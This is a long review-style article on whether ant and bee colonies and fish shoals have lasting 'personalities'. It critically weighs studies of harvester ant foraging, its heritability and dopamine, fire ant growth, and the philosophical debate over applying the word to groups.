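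The effect of hunger can also depend on danger. In a 2022 experiment, researchers deprived Argentine ants of sugar, protein or both, then let them forage with or without formic acid, a chemical sign that competing ants are near. Hungry ants foraged more vigorously for the food they lacked when there was no formic acid, but became more cautious when it was present. One of the researchers, quoted by the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, said this supports the idea that animals in good condition are better able to take risks. An experimenter might therefore judge a hungry colony bolder than a well-fed one in a safe test but more timid in a dangerous test.

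Parasites can make a colony more aggressive for days. Slave-making ants raid colonies of *Temnothorax longispinosus* for brood, and often kill workers and the queen. Pamminger, Scharf and colleagues (2011), in *Increased host aggression as an induced defense against slave-making ants*, found that colonies reacted more aggressively to a slave-maker than to a non-parasitic competitor. Their aggression stayed high for three days after they encountered a slave-maker, but had subsided after two weeks. An experimenter who tests colonies on two successive days could therefore mistake the effect of a recent encounter for a lasting trait.

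Other responses may last longer because they change the colony's mix of workers. *Pheidole pallidula* colonies that detect other colonies nearby produce a larger share of soldiers, and the extra soldiers would remain even if the neighbours left. Horna-Lowell and colleagues suggest that this may change the colony's personality, but they cite no measurements of such a change.

*T. longispinosus* colonies are more aggressive in denser populations, but *The development of collective personality* (2014) reports that changing the density experimentally did not change how colonies defended themselves. The review suggests that the populations may have evolved different levels of aggression. The same species can therefore have one component of aggression that rises and falls within two weeks and another that does not change quickly when a colony's neighbours do.

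### Does a colony mellow with age?

Horna-Lowell and colleagues cite 1991 research by Gordon that found young red harvester ant colonies to be more aggressive than old ones towards other colonies of their species. *The development of collective personality* cites the same research but describes larger colonies as less aggressive. New colonies start small, so both descriptions could be right, and it is unclear whether age or size affects aggression. The ageing of individual workers probably doesn't explain the difference, because workers live for only about a year whether their colony is 2 years old or 20.

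The pattern isn't general. Aggression in *T. rugatulus* was related to neither the age nor the size of the colony.

Where age affects a colony's behavior, its effects can be mistaken for personality. If we test a 3-year-old harvester-ant colony and a 15-year-old one every week for a summer, the younger one may be more aggressive each time. Ten years later, it may be just as mild as the older one was. To find out whether it is unusually aggressive, we would have to compare it with colonies of the same age, and preferably the same size.

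### How can a trait outlast the workers?

The best evidence that a trait can outlast a colony's workers comes from Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*. They ran 94 trials on 17 red harvester ant colonies over three years, changing the rate at which foragers returned and measuring how many others went out. Differences between colonies in foraging activity persisted from year to year, even though few if any of the ants in the first year's trials would have been alive in the third.

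The workers were replaced, but much else probably stayed the same. About 10% of red harvester ant colonies successfully move in a given year, so roughly four in five would stay in the same nest for two years. A typical colony would also have kept its queen, its neighbours and perhaps some of its stored seeds. The study therefore shows that the trait outlasts the workers, but it doesn't show what maintains the trait.

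The queen may help a colony keep its traits, since she keeps producing workers with her own genes and those of the males she mated with. *The development of collective personality* describes honeybees that researchers bred for high or low sensitivity to sugar. Their colonies specialised in collecting nectar or pollen, so inherited differences can give a colony a foraging habit. In bumblebees, more cautious queens tend to have more cautious workers. The review predicts that if a beekeeper replaced the queen of a nectar colony with one from the pollen line, the colony would gradually change its habit, but it reports no experiment testing this.

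The speed of the change would help show what a trait depends on. If a tenth of the remaining original workers died each week and the new queen's daughters replaced them, about half of the original workers would be left after 7 weeks and 12% after 20. A trait that depended on the workers' genes should shift at roughly that pace, while one that depended on the nest should not shift.

The nest itself may also help preserve a colony's traits, because tunnels can last longer than the ants that dug them. Evidence from black harvester ants supports this but does not prove it. Stored food could have a similar effect if a colony with plenty of seeds forages less and its next generation of workers inherits the surplus. Diet does change behaviour, but it is conjecture that a food store preserves a colony's habits.

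Older workers might also pass on a colony's habits by influencing younger ones. Honeybees that join a new colony adjust towards its level of aggression, which shows that such influence exists, but not that it maintains a trait for years. Adults can also affect larvae. Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* drum their antennae on the nest while feeding the larvae that will become workers. Researchers imitated this drumming later in the season, when larvae would normally become queens, and the larvae stored less fat, as workers do. The experiment did not test whether adults pass on a colony's behaviour.

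Imitation alone could preserve a trait only if it were very accurate. Suppose a colony is unusually aggressive, and each new generation of workers acquires 80% of the previous generation's difference from the average colony. After five generations, 33% of the original difference would remain, and after ten, 11%. In red harvester ants, ten generations would take about ten years, less than half of a colony's life. A trait that lasts longer probably depends on something more durable, such as the queen or the nest, that influences each new generation in the same way.

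## Are colony traits inherited, and do they affect survival?

Some colony traits appear to be partly heritable, and a few are linked to how well a colony grows or reproduces. The best field evidence comes from red harvester ants, whose daughter colonies tend to cut back on foraging on the same days as their parent colonies. In that population, colonies that foraged less in hot, dry weather were more likely to have daughter colonies, but foraging activity had no detectable link with survival. Almost all the evidence on reproduction and growth is correlational, so something other than the trait may explain why some colonies do better.

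### What selection requires

Natural selection can change a colony trait only if colonies vary in it, daughter colonies resemble their parents, and the trait affects how many daughter colonies a colony produces. A standard formula in genetics, the breeder's equation, shows how these conditions combine:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between a trait's average among parent colonies and its average among all colonies, counting each parent once for every daughter colony it has. Suppose colonies cut their foraging by an average of 20% on dry days, but the average among parents is 30%. The selection differential is then 10 percentage points. If heritability is 0.4, the next generation will cut its foraging by an average of 24%. If heritability is zero, the average will still be 20%, even though colonies that cut their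 foraging more had more daughter colonies.

A trait can be highly repeatable without being heritable. For example, a colony may forage quickly every summer because its nest has a wide entrance, but its daughter colonies will dig or find their own nests and may not forage as quickly.

Selection in ants acts most strongly at the colony level (Tschinkel, 2011, *The Organization of Foraging in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta*), so these conditions apply to the colony as a unit. Genes still affect a colony's behaviour through individual workers.

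### How harvester ants regulate their foraging

Red harvester ant colonies get water by breaking down the fats in seeds, but their foragers lose water while searching for those seeds in the sun. They lose more water on each trip when the day is dry.

In their 94 trials, Gordon and colleagues caught all the returning foragers for three minutes. They then fitted a model in which the rate of departures changes from moment to moment:

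new departure rate = old departure rate − 0.05 × ants leaving + c × ants returning with food

The number c measures how strongly each returning ant stimulates others to go out. The departure rate settles when the last two terms cancel, with c/0.05 ants leaving for each one that returns. If c is 0.04, only 0.8 ants leave for each return, so foraging dwindles. If c is 0.06, 1.2 ants leave for each return, and foraging grows until something else, such as a shortage of food, limits it. A small change in how ants respond to one another can therefore have a large effect on the colony.

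In the experiments, c was higher on humid days, but foraging rates were not related to humidity, probably because the supply of seeds mattered more on the days when the colonies were tested. Colonies differed consistently in how much they foraged but not detectably in c. Gordon (2015) argues in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* that differences in foraging must come from differences in how ants respond to these contacts. The trials don't show this, but it may be right, since only five of the 17 colonies had trials in more than one year and modest differences in c would have been easy to miss.

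### Which colonies cut back on dry days?

The later five-year study directly examined how colonies respond to dry weather. Gordon and colleagues classed a colony as consistently reducing its foraging if, in most of the years they observed it, it foraged at least 20% less on the two or three driest days than on the most humid ones. Of the 93 colonies observed in at least two years, 35 (38%) met this standard, while 22 (24%) rarely or never reduced their foraging by that much.

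These figures are weaker evidence of lasting differences than they appear. The researchers observed most colonies in only two or three years. If every colony had the same 50% chance of cutting back each year, about 33 of the 93 would meet the standard by luck, and if the chance were 40%, about 22 would. The 35 colonies also responded more strongly to dry weather than others did, but the researchers had used the same observations to select them for responding strongly.

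Better evidence comes from differences that the researchers did not use to classify the colonies. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which workers from colonies that cut back on foraging on dry days were less able to tolerate water loss, perhaps because of differences in their waxy coating. This suggests that the colonies really do differ, and that some forage less on dry days because going out is more dangerous for their workers.

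### Do daughter colonies resemble their parents?

Gordon's group used genetic markers to match colonies with the parent colonies their founding queens came from. Daughter colonies resembled their parents in how they regulated foraging, particularly in which days they reduced it.

A shared location is unlikely to explain why daughter colonies resemble their parent colonies, because young queens fly far from the parent colony before they start a nest. The two colonies don't share workers either, so the daughter colony's ants can't have learned the behavior from the parent colony's ants. If genes are responsible, the resemblance should be only partial, because the daughter colony's workers are nieces of the parent colony's workers and also carry genes from the unrelated males their mother mated with.

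The queen could pass on more than genes. She grew up in the parent colony, and the food and water she received there might affect her eggs or the first workers she raises. Researchers could separate these influences by moving young larvae destined to become queens between colonies, then testing whether the colonies they later start behave like those of their genetic mothers or their foster mothers.

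In *Intraspecific Variation among Social Insect Colonies*, Bockoven, Wilder and Eubanks (2015) used red imported fire ants, *Solenopsis invicta*, for a laboratory test of inheritance. They collected newly mated queens in Texas and let each one found a colony under standard conditions. Fire ant queens usually mate with only one male, so each colony's workers were full sisters. After at least six months, they took three groups of about 1,300 workers from each of 15 colonies and tested the groups separately.

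A group's colony of origin explained about 50% of the variation in exploration and about 45% of the variation in recruitment to food and in activity outside the nest. Bockoven and colleagues treat these figures as rough estimates of broad-sense heritability, which includes genetic effects of every kind. But with 15 colonies and only three groups from each, colony of origin would appear to explain about 30% of the variation even if the colonies did not differ, because chance makes the averages of small samples differ. Correcting for this with the published test statistics gives roughly 24% to 43%. The result for recruitment was not quite statistically significant.

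Even the corrected values may overestimate heritability. The three groups from each colony shared a mother and had spent months in the same nest before the researchers separated them, so an infection or a poorly nourished queen could have made them alike. The experiment does rule out differences between wild nests as the cause, since these colonies had never lived in one.

Selective breeding is a more direct test, because researchers choose which colonies reproduce and measure the result in their descendants. Bockoven and colleagues cite an experiment by Page and Fondrk in which a single generation of selection changed how much pollen honeybee colonies stored. The heritability of this trait was about 0.5. This result and the breeding of gentler bees show that selection can change colony behaviour, but not that selection favours those changes in the wild.

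### Do cautious colonies leave more offspring?

The harvester ant study is unusual because it counts a colony's offspring in the field. Gordon reports that colonies that foraged less when it was hot and dry were more likely to have daughter colonies. A colony can store seeds for many months, so missing a morning's foraging is not necessarily dangerous. She does not know how saving water by foraging less leads to more offspring, but suggests that young queens and males may be better hydrated when they leave on their mating flight.

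The count of daughter colonies covers only half of a colony's reproduction. Each queen mates with many males, and the researchers did not track which colonies those males came from. Males from a colony with few daughter colonies might have fathered workers in many others.

A colony's caution could also be a result of its success rather than a cause. Gordon and colleagues observed that colonies seem to stay inside when they have collected a lot of food in the previous few days. A colony in a rich area might therefore forage less on bad days because it has plenty of seeds, and produce more queens for the same reason. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because daughter colonies resemble their parents even though they live elsewhere. A stronger test would be to give extra seeds or water to randomly chosen colonies and count their daughter colonies over the following years.

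### What dopamine does to foragers

If colonies inherit different responses to dry air, their workers' bodies or brains must differ. Friedman, Pilko and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Dopamine in the Collective Regulation of Foraging*, looked for such differences in the brains of red harvester ant foragers. They compared three colonies that cut back strongly on foraging on dry days with three that did not. About 270 of some 20,000 gene transcripts differed in abundance between the two groups, including several involved in making dopamine and related chemical signals.

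The researchers then fed dopamine to some foragers from each of nine wild colonies, gave others from the same colonies a control treatment, and counted their trips the next day. In a separate laboratory test, the same dose had raised brain dopamine to about 2.7 times its usual level. The foragers fed dopamine made 20.5% more trips than their control nestmates in 2016 and 10.3% more in 2017. A drug that blocks dopamine production reduced trips by 19.1%, although the researchers did not measure how much it lowered dopamine in these ants.

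Because the experiment manipulated dopamine, it shows that dopamine can affect how often an ant forages. Comparing nestmates also removes most differences between colonies as an explanation. It is much less clear whether dopamine explains why colonies differ. Colonies that cut back foraging more in dry weather did respond more strongly to dopamine, with a correlation of about 0.72. But the researchers measured a colony's sensitivity to dry air by how many trips it lost for each percentage-point drop in humidity, so a colony with more foragers could score higher because it had more trips to lose.

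A colony's response to dopamine in 2016 did not predict its response in 2017, though we would expect it to if the response were a lasting colony trait. The colonies also differed in the ratio of dopamine to serotonin in their foragers' brains, but this ratio was unrelated to how much the colonies cut back on foraging. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the relevant differences may lie in particular parts of the brain or in the receptors that detect dopamine. They did not test whether daughter colonies inherit any of these differences.

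### Bold colonies and the heat

*Aphaenogaster senilis*, a Mediterranean ant, often forages at temperatures close to the highest it can tolerate. In *A proactive–reactive syndrome affects group success in an ant species*, Blight, Albet Díaz-Mariblanca and colleagues (2015) used it to test whether boldness has both benefits and drawbacks. They set up 27 laboratory colonies from queens and pupae collected in southern Spain, then removed the older workers once the young ones had emerged. The remaining workers were similar in age and had spent their adult lives in the same conditions, but they had been larvae in the wild, where their conditions could have differed.

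Blight and colleagues tested groups of 100 foragers from each colony when the colonies were 6 weeks old and again at 17 weeks. In the 22 colonies tested twice, repeatability was 0.37 for exploration, 0.40 for foraging and 0.47 for activity at dangerous temperatures. Colonies that explored more tended to forage more and to be more aggressive towards intruders. The researchers call these colonies proactive and those at the other end of the range reactive.

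They then matched each of the six most proactive colonies against two of the others, with ten pieces of biscuit to compete for. The proactive colonies took an average of 7.5 pieces and their rivals took 2.5. Each side had 50 foragers, so the proactive colonies did not win by outnumbering their rivals.

The evidence that workers in bold colonies die at higher rates is much weaker. The paper's abstract says they do, and Kolay and colleagues repeat this in their review. However, the article reports no death counts, and its discussion says only that such colonies "may suffer greater mortality". The researchers instead counted how many ants were on a hotplate as it warmed from 46 °C, the temperature at which workers can no longer escape, to 60 °C.

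Even that count may not measure a willingness to take risks. The ants had been foraging on the plate at room temperature before the experimenters switched it on, and colonies with more ants there beforehand also had more when it was hot (correlations of 0.57 in the first round and 0.68 in the second). Some colonies may have had more ants on the hot plate only because more were already there. Starting each colony with the same number of ants on the plate and counting the dead would show whether bold colonies lose more ants to the heat.

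### Does more activity mean more growth?

In fire ants, colonies with more workers active outside the nest grew less. Bockoven and colleagues divided each of 33 wild colonies into two smaller ones, each with two queens, 50 brood and about 2,000 workers. They measured the colonies' behaviour before and after keeping them for five weeks in slightly different foraging arenas, then weighed all the ants and brood. The correlation between initial activity and final weight was −0.31, and the most active colonies ended up as little as a third of the weight of less active ones.

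The direction of this result is easy to miss because the abstract states only that activity was "significantly correlated with colony growth", and the review by Kolay and colleagues also doesn't specify whether foraging behaviour was positively or negatively related to growth.

The result is also fairly weak. Differences in activity accounted for about 9% of the variation in final weight. The analysis treated the 66 experimental colonies as independent, although each pair came from one original colony. With 33 independent colonies, a correlation of −0.31 would have a P value of about 0.08. Bockoven and colleagues suggest that the active ants may have dried out, aged faster or neglected work inside the nest. The benefits of activity were probably small in this experiment because the researchers supplied food near the nest three times a week. In the field, active colonies might find food that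 others miss, but they would also meet predators and competitors.

The rock ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* seems at first to contradict this. Bengston, Shin and Dornhaus (2016), in *Life-history strategy and behavioral type*, compared how many workers colonies produced with how many new queens and males. Risk-tolerant colonies grew faster and invested more in reproduction, while risk-averse colonies put relatively more of their resources into workers. This risk tolerance is the syndrome Bengston and Dornhaus had described earlier in this species, in which risk-prone colonies are more aggressive.

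The two studies may both be right, because they measured different traits. The relevant measure was the number of workers outside the nest in fire ants, and a combination of behaviours in rock ants. Bockoven and colleagues note that a rock ant colony's general activity was unrelated to the rest of the syndrome, so a colony might fight readily without having many workers outside.

The rock ant result may also partly reflect where the colonies came from. Bengston (2018), in *Life-history and behavioral trait covariation across 3 years in Temnothorax ants*, followed two populations and found strong evidence that the more risk-tolerant one grew faster and put more energy into reproduction. The evidence for the same link among colonies within a population was weaker. Two populations can differ in climate, food and other ways, so a difference between them doesn't show whether a more risk-tolerant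 colony does better than others in the same population.

### From food to daughter colonies

These studies measure success at different stages. Food allows a colony to raise workers, workers help it to raise queens and males, and some of those queens found new colonies. Blight and colleagues measured only food, while Bockoven and colleagues measured food and workers. Bengston and colleagues measured success up to the production of queens and males, and Gordon's group counted new colonies.

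Fire ant colonies that sent more workers to a food source collected more food, but the amount a colony collected was unrelated to its final weight. A heavier colony also isn't always reproducing more. Tschinkel found that fire ant colonies shrink in spring, when they raise queens and males and no longer produce enough workers to replace those that die. An experimenter who weighed colonies in spring could mistake high reproduction for poor growth.

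Survival matters too, because a colony that lives longer has more chances to reproduce. However, the link between honeybee traits and winter survival may only reflect colony size.

### Why don't all colonies end up the same?

Colonies may still differ partly because the best behaviour depends on conditions. If one behaviour were always best, selection would tend to make it more common and reduce the inherited variation. Blight and colleagues suggest that proactive *A. senilis* colonies do better where competition for food is intense, and reactive ones where the heat is more dangerous. If conditions vary between places or years, both types could persist. This explanation fits their results but needs testing in wild colonies.

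The spread of fire ants across the southern United States suggests another way location could matter. The ants reached Mississippi around 1940 and Texas around 1975. Bockoven and colleagues found that Texas colonies sent about 40% more workers to food on the ground than Mississippi colonies did, as we would expect if the most active ants spread fastest and bred with one another at the edge of the invasion. But they sampled only one site in each state, so some other difference between the sites could explain the result.

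Caution may no longer benefit harvester ant colonies as it once did. Gordon and colleagues found that cautious colonies had more daughter colonies early in the drought that began in the American Southwest around 2000. As the drought has deepened, seeds have become scarcer and each colony needs a larger area to feed itself. Colonies that stay in on dry days may no longer store enough food, especially if their neighbours keep foraging. Counting daughter colonies again for the later years of the drought would show whether selection still favours caution.

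## Is "personality" the right word for what colonies have?

"Personality" is a reasonable word for colonies if it means only that some differ from others in lasting ways. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that a colony has a mind or temperament of its own. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* (Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto, 2021) argues that lasting differences are not enough to justify the word, and that it is sometimes only a metaphor when applied to colonies.

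### The case for the word

Biologists who speak of colony personality apply the definition they use for single animals to the whole colony. That definition doesn't mention brains or feelings, and biologists have also applied it to sea anemones and bacteria. Someone who rejects colony personality because a colony has no brain would have to reject those uses too.

Experimenters can also use the definition to decide what to measure, and the result can be negative. Menges and colleagues, for example, tested exploration in three kinds of meadow ant and found no lasting differences between colonies.

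The comparison with single animals has also suggested useful experiments, such as testing whether aggressive colonies are also exploratory, whether a colony keeps its traits when it moves, and whether bold colonies collect more food. But the repeated tests matter more than the name, since Crosland and Gordon measured lasting differences between colonies around 1990 without calling them personality.

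### A machine with a personality?

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a device made of four electrical units that affected one another. After a disturbance, it settled back into a stable state. Japyassú and colleagues imagine several Homeostats that start from slightly different configurations. Each would recover at its own pace, and the differences would reappear in every test. Under the usual definition of personality, a simple machine would therefore have one, which the researchers consider absurd.

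If we timed ten kettles boiling a litre of water four times each, some would be slower every time, and the repeatability might well exceed 0.9. High repeatability shows that differences last, but not what kind of thing has them.

Limiting the definition to living things wouldn't explain why being alive should matter. Japyassú and colleagues suggest that personality depends on how an animal handles information. They define it as an individual's particular way of sensing and processing information, and treat lasting differences in behaviour as its result. Ants of one species all have the same kind of nervous system, so a biologist comparing them can assume that each one processes information. We can't assume that a group processes information as a whole, because its members might produce a consistent score without coordinating.

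A calculation supports this worry. Suppose that lasting differences between animals give their activity a variance of 4, and that changes from trial to trial add a variance of 6. The repeatability for single animals is then 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.4. If we put the animals at random into groups of four whose members ignore one another, and score each group by its average, both variances are divided by four, giving 1 and 1.5. The repeatability for groups is then 1 / (1 + 1.5), also 0.4. The groups differ as consistently as the animals do, even though their members never interact.

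This matters most for small groups, since large random groups would be nearly alike.

### Three conditions for a social personality

Japyassú and colleagues propose a stricter test drawn from the organisational approach, a school in the philosophy of biology that studies how the parts of a living system maintain one another. Their main source is a 2015 book by Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. On this approach, a group has a personality of its own only if it processes information as a group, which requires three things.

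A bee's gut and wings are mutually dependent structures, because each helps to maintain the other. The gut absorbs the nutrients that the wings need, and the wings carry the bee to the food that the gut needs. A sealed bottle half full of water also contains a cycle, in which the sun evaporates the water and it condenses and runs back down, but neither the sun nor the glass depends on that cycle.

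An ant trail, like the bee, helps to maintain itself. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on her way home, and the ants that follow the scent add more. But Japyassú and colleagues, who compare the trail to a candle flame, count the whole trail as one structure, with no other structure for it to depend on. Two trails to different foods also fail the condition if each simply grows or shrinks as ants join or leave it.

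Honeybee swarms are more complex. Scouts dance to recruit other bees to a possible nest site, and they give bees dancing for rival sites stop signals, which make those bees more likely to stop dancing. Each group of dancers therefore affects the others. Japyassú and colleagues think this meets the condition, but that is a generous reading. The gut and the wings keep each other working, whereas rival groups of dancers suppress each other, and each would grow faster if the other disappeared.

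The example of nectar collection fits better. Foragers can keep unloading nectar only if other bees store it, and those bees rely on foragers for their supply. A forager that performs a tremble dance recruits more bees to process the nectar.

A nervous system doesn't simply follow the body's chemistry or outside events. Its signals travel much faster than the body's metabolism changes, so it can coordinate distant parts. A swarm has no separate system like this, so its social dynamics aren't decoupled from those of individual bees. Stop signals and dances carry the swarm's information, but they are also the interactions between bees that a separate system would have to coordinate.

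An ant trail depends less on individual ants, because the scent remains after the ant that left it has gone. But the trail changes more slowly than the contacts between ants, and Japyassú and colleagues doubt that such a slow process could coordinate a whole colony as events unfold.

**Regulation of collective decisions.** The system must also have something that becomes active when its normal working is about to fail, and that restores or reorganises it. For a colony, this would take at least three social structures: two that depend on each other and a third that changes how they interact when necessary. A stop signal doesn't qualify by itself, because it is part of the swarm's ordinary process of choosing. An ant that adds less scent to a poor trail doesn't qualify either, because she is regulating her own contribution, and Japyassú and colleagues are looking for a structure that regulates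 the trails.

### The seven cases

Japyassú and colleagues applied these conditions to seven well-studied examples.

| Collective behaviour | Mutually dependent structures? | Decoupled from individual dynamics? | Regulation of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest choice in *Temnothorax* ants | No | No | No |
| Nest choice in honeybees | Yes | No | No |
| Recruitment to food in *Lasius niger* | No | Yes | No |
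| Choice between food trails in Pharaoh's ants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recruitment to food in the leafcutter *Atta cephalotes* | No | Yes | No |
| Choice between food sources in honeybees | Yes | No | No |
| Coordination of different tasks in honeybees | Yes | No | No |

*Temnothorax* ants fail all three conditions. A scout leads one nestmate at a time to a site, and she waits longer before recruiting if the site is poor. Once enough ants have gathered there, the scouts start carrying nestmates instead, which is faster. The groups at different sites compete by growing at different rates rather than by sending each other signals.

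Pharaoh's ants come closest, but Japyassú and colleagues describe them inconsistently. These ants put a repellent scent on trails that lead to no food, which the researchers first treat as an interaction between trails. The researchers later say the same trails barely interact, and conclude that lasting differences in how colonies choose between trails would not be evidence of social personality.

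None of the seven meets the third condition, but the evidence for this is thin. Japyassú and colleagues accept that a regulating structure could exist but think it unlikely because colonies are so decentralised. Most of the studies they reviewed were about how colonies make choices, and could easily miss a mechanism that operates only when a choice goes wrong. A better test would be to disrupt a decision, perhaps by keeping a swarm evenly divided between two identical sites, and see whether the bees start doing something they don't do in ordinary decisions.

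The table also omits aggression and nest building, two of the traits with the best evidence of lasting differences in ants. Aggression would probably fail the test too. When honeybees attack, stinging releases a scent that prompts more stinging, so the attack looks much like a single trail that maintains itself.

### Is a honeybee colony a superorganism?

Two years earlier, *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) had used the same approach and reached a more favourable conclusion, arguing that honeybee colonies do regulate themselves at a higher level. Moreno's book had supplied the three conditions. Japyassú and colleagues don't discuss the 2019 paper's argument.

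A rising level of juvenile hormone moves a honeybee worker from nursing to other work in the nest, and then to foraging. Foragers produce a chemical that delays this change in younger bees, so a colony with plenty of foragers produces new ones more slowly. Canciani and colleagues regard this way of dividing up jobs as ordinary feedback among the workers.

Other signals come from outside the workforce: scents from the queen and older brood slow the workers' development, while a scent from young brood speeds it up. Canciani and colleagues call these signals decoupled because the queen and brood don't pass through the same series of jobs as the workers, and the signals work on a different timescale from the workers' hormones. When a swarm settles in a new nest, no new workers emerge for at least three weeks. Some of the older bees go back to nursing, and their glands that produce food for larvae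 regrow. Canciani and colleagues suggest that the scents of the queen and brood cause this reversal.

They also compare honeybees with the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*. When a wasp queen dies, foraging almost stops and workers begin to lay eggs and eat one another's brood. When a honeybee queen dies, workers raise new queens by enlarging the cells of some young larvae and feeding them royal jelly, while the rest of the colony keeps working.

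Queen replacement looks like the kind of regulation that Japyassú and colleagues could not find, because it begins when the colony is in danger and restores normal functioning. But it does not regulate a collective decision such as choosing a nest. The claim that the brood's signals are independent of the workers is also debatable, since the workers decide how many larvae to feed. The two papers mainly show that the answer depends on which process we examine and how strictly we interpret "decoupled".

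The disagreement continues an older debate about superorganisms. In 1911, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony to an animal's body. In a passage quoted in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, he likened the queen to an egg and the types of worker to the body's tissues. According to Canciani and colleagues, the idea lost favour after the 1960s, as biologists turned to explanations based on genes and kinship. It returned in 1989, when Wilson and Sober argued that a colony is a superorganism if natural selection acts more strongly between colonies than within them.

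Selection can explain why workers cooperate, but it doesn't show that a colony thinks. Selection also acts on trees, which have no nervous system.

### Does a colony think?

Some researchers compare colonies to brains. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* attributes the cognitive power of ants to the interactions among them, since each ant's brain is small. Others call a colony a "liquid brain", in which moving insects take the place of fixed neurons. The stop signals of honeybees fit this comparison well, because groups of neurons that favour different actions can inhibit one another in a similar way.

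The comparison also has limits, because neurons have stable connections, while contacts between members of a swarm are brief, anonymous and unreliable. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* says this might make a swarm a poor imitation of a brain, but adds that ants, fish and birds have considerable individual abilities, which may help a group perform better than its loose network would suggest.

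Gordon is more sceptical. In an essay for *Boston Review*, she warns that even scientists tend to credit ant colonies with extra powers. Her example is the Argentine ant. Some researchers described these ants as forming one enormous "super-colony" across California because ants from different nests rarely fight. Gordon's group found that nests only 200 metres apart were genetically distinct, and that colonies did not share food. The ants do fight when their scents differ enough. When a lab technician fed a cockroach to some Argentine ants, others attacked the ones that had eaten it.

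Gordon argues that no ant knows what state her colony is in, and that the colony "has no central purpose". She considers it an open question whether colonies resemble brains in more than superficial ways. The lack of central control doesn't answer that question, because brains have no chain of command either.

Her doubts count against explaining lasting differences between colonies by what a colony wants or fears, but not against the differences themselves, which she has measured for decades. We can call a harvester ant colony cautious because it sends out fewer foragers on dry days, without implying that it has weighed the risk.

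Traniello and Avarguès-Weber (2023), in *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, recommend similar restraint. They would keep "collective intelligence" for a group that completes tasks more efficiently and accurately than any of its members could, but drop "swarm intelligence" and "distributed intelligence" as too vague. For terms from human psychology, they prefer forms such as "emotion-like", which suggest a similar function without implying the same experience. By that reasoning, biologists could call differences between colonies "personality-like". The suffix would be a useful reminder for the public, but specialists need it less because their definition of personality already leaves out experience.

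### Does the argument ask too much of colonies?

Japyassú and colleagues accept that psychological terms can apply literally to a single ant or bee. They hold ants and colonies to the same standard in principle, since the three conditions describe what a nervous system does, but in practice they ask for much more evidence from colonies.

Japyassú and colleagues require a colony to meet every condition separately for each behaviour, but they assume that an ant has a suitable nervous system, and their table includes no individual insects. When Maák and colleagues measured aggression in individual red ants, they did not check whether the circuits in an ant's brain depended on one another, or whether another circuit took over when the others failed.

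Some of this difference is fair, because we know that every ant has a brain but not whether a colony has anything equivalent. But the three conditions go well beyond the short definition of personality as a particular way of sensing and processing information. A harvester ant colony arguably meets that definition, because the number of foragers it sends out depends on how quickly others find seeds. The colony may still lack a separate social system that controls this process.

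The argument therefore works against anyone who treats repeatability as evidence of a social mind. It is a much weaker reason to stop using the word "personality" if a biologist means only that one colony is more aggressive than another across repeated tests.

### Fish that had only just met

Studies of fish show that groups can differ consistently from one another without being superorganisms. A shoal has no queen, and its members reproduce separately. In the experiments described here, the researchers also assembled the shoals at random, so the fish in each one had no shared family or history to make them alike.

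*Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making* describes a 2025 experiment on 18 shoals of four female guppies. The researchers filmed each shoal in a five-armed maze once a day for four days, twice with added white noise and twice without. Repeatability was 0.68 for swimming speed, 0.71 for how closely the fish kept together, 0.74 for the number of moves into the arms and 0.78 for how often fish followed one another into an arm. The noise made the fish follow one another slightly less often but had no clear effect on their speed or cohesion.

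These values are high, but the trials were only a day apart, and each shoal lived in its own small net between trials. A shoal that was hungry or stressed might have stayed that way all week. The researchers also couldn't identify individual fish from day to day, so they leave open whether the differences came from individual fish or from their interactions.

The study's title shows one danger of the word "personality". It names group personality as the cause of the variation, but group personality is usually defined as the lasting part of that variation. Saying that a shoal has a fast personality therefore doesn't explain why it is fast. The cause would have to be something else, such as the size of the fish, their temperaments or how they respond to one another.

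An earlier experiment on sticklebacks gives better evidence that interactions matter. Jolles, Laskowski and colleagues (2018), in *Repeatable group differences in the collective behaviour of stickleback shoals*, formed 25 random groups of five. Members of each group lived in different tanks and met only during the trials. The researchers tested the groups in an open tank, then in one with food, and finally in one with food and plants.

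All the groups of fish changed their behaviour with their surroundings. They typically swam at 3.3 centimetres a second in the open tank, 2.0 when there was food and 4.6 after they had eaten it. Yet some groups were consistently faster than others across these situations, with a repeatability of 0.49. Repeatability was lower for alignment (0.29), for how clearly some fish led the rest (0.29) and for cohesion (0.21).

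The result for speed is the most informative. Jolles and colleagues separated lasting differences in speed between groups from those between fish in the same group. Groups differed a lot, but fish in the same group showed no lasting differences. Chance had decided which group each fish joined, so if the fish had ignored one another, nearly all the lasting variation would have been between individuals. The fish must therefore have been matching one another's pace.

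MacGregor and Ioannou (2021), in *Collective motion diminishes, but variation between groups emerges, through time*, tested 12 random groups of eight sticklebacks up to 12 times over four weeks. On average, the groups became slower, less aligned and more spread out, but some changed much more than others, so the differences between groups grew.

To compare groups of fish, MacGregor and Ioannou borrowed a method from research on individual animals that measures both each animal's average behaviour and how steeply its behaviour changes. This is a good example of the practical value of treating a group like an individual. They did not calculate a single repeatability because its value would have depended on the day. The cause of the growing differences between groups is uncertain. The fish in each group may have adjusted to one another, or conditions in the groups' separate tanks may have diverged.

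### When the members explain the trait

*Consistent Individual Differences Drive Collective Behavior and Group Functioning of Schooling Fish*, a related analysis of the shoals that Jolles and colleagues studied, explained much of the shoals' behaviour by the traits of individual fish. It combined computer models of how fish move together with tracking of fish whose temperaments the researchers had already tested. Japyassú and colleagues describe the two main traits as sociability and exploration, and report that the model predicted a group's structure, leadership and foraging. They argue that when individual traits predict a group's behaviour in this way, there is no reason to measure personality in both the individuals and the group.

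Explaining a trait doesn't make it less real. Dopamine affects how often a harvester ant forages, and we still say the ant forages. Similarly, a shoal's alignment is still a property of the shoal even if we can predict it from the fish, because alignment requires more than one fish.

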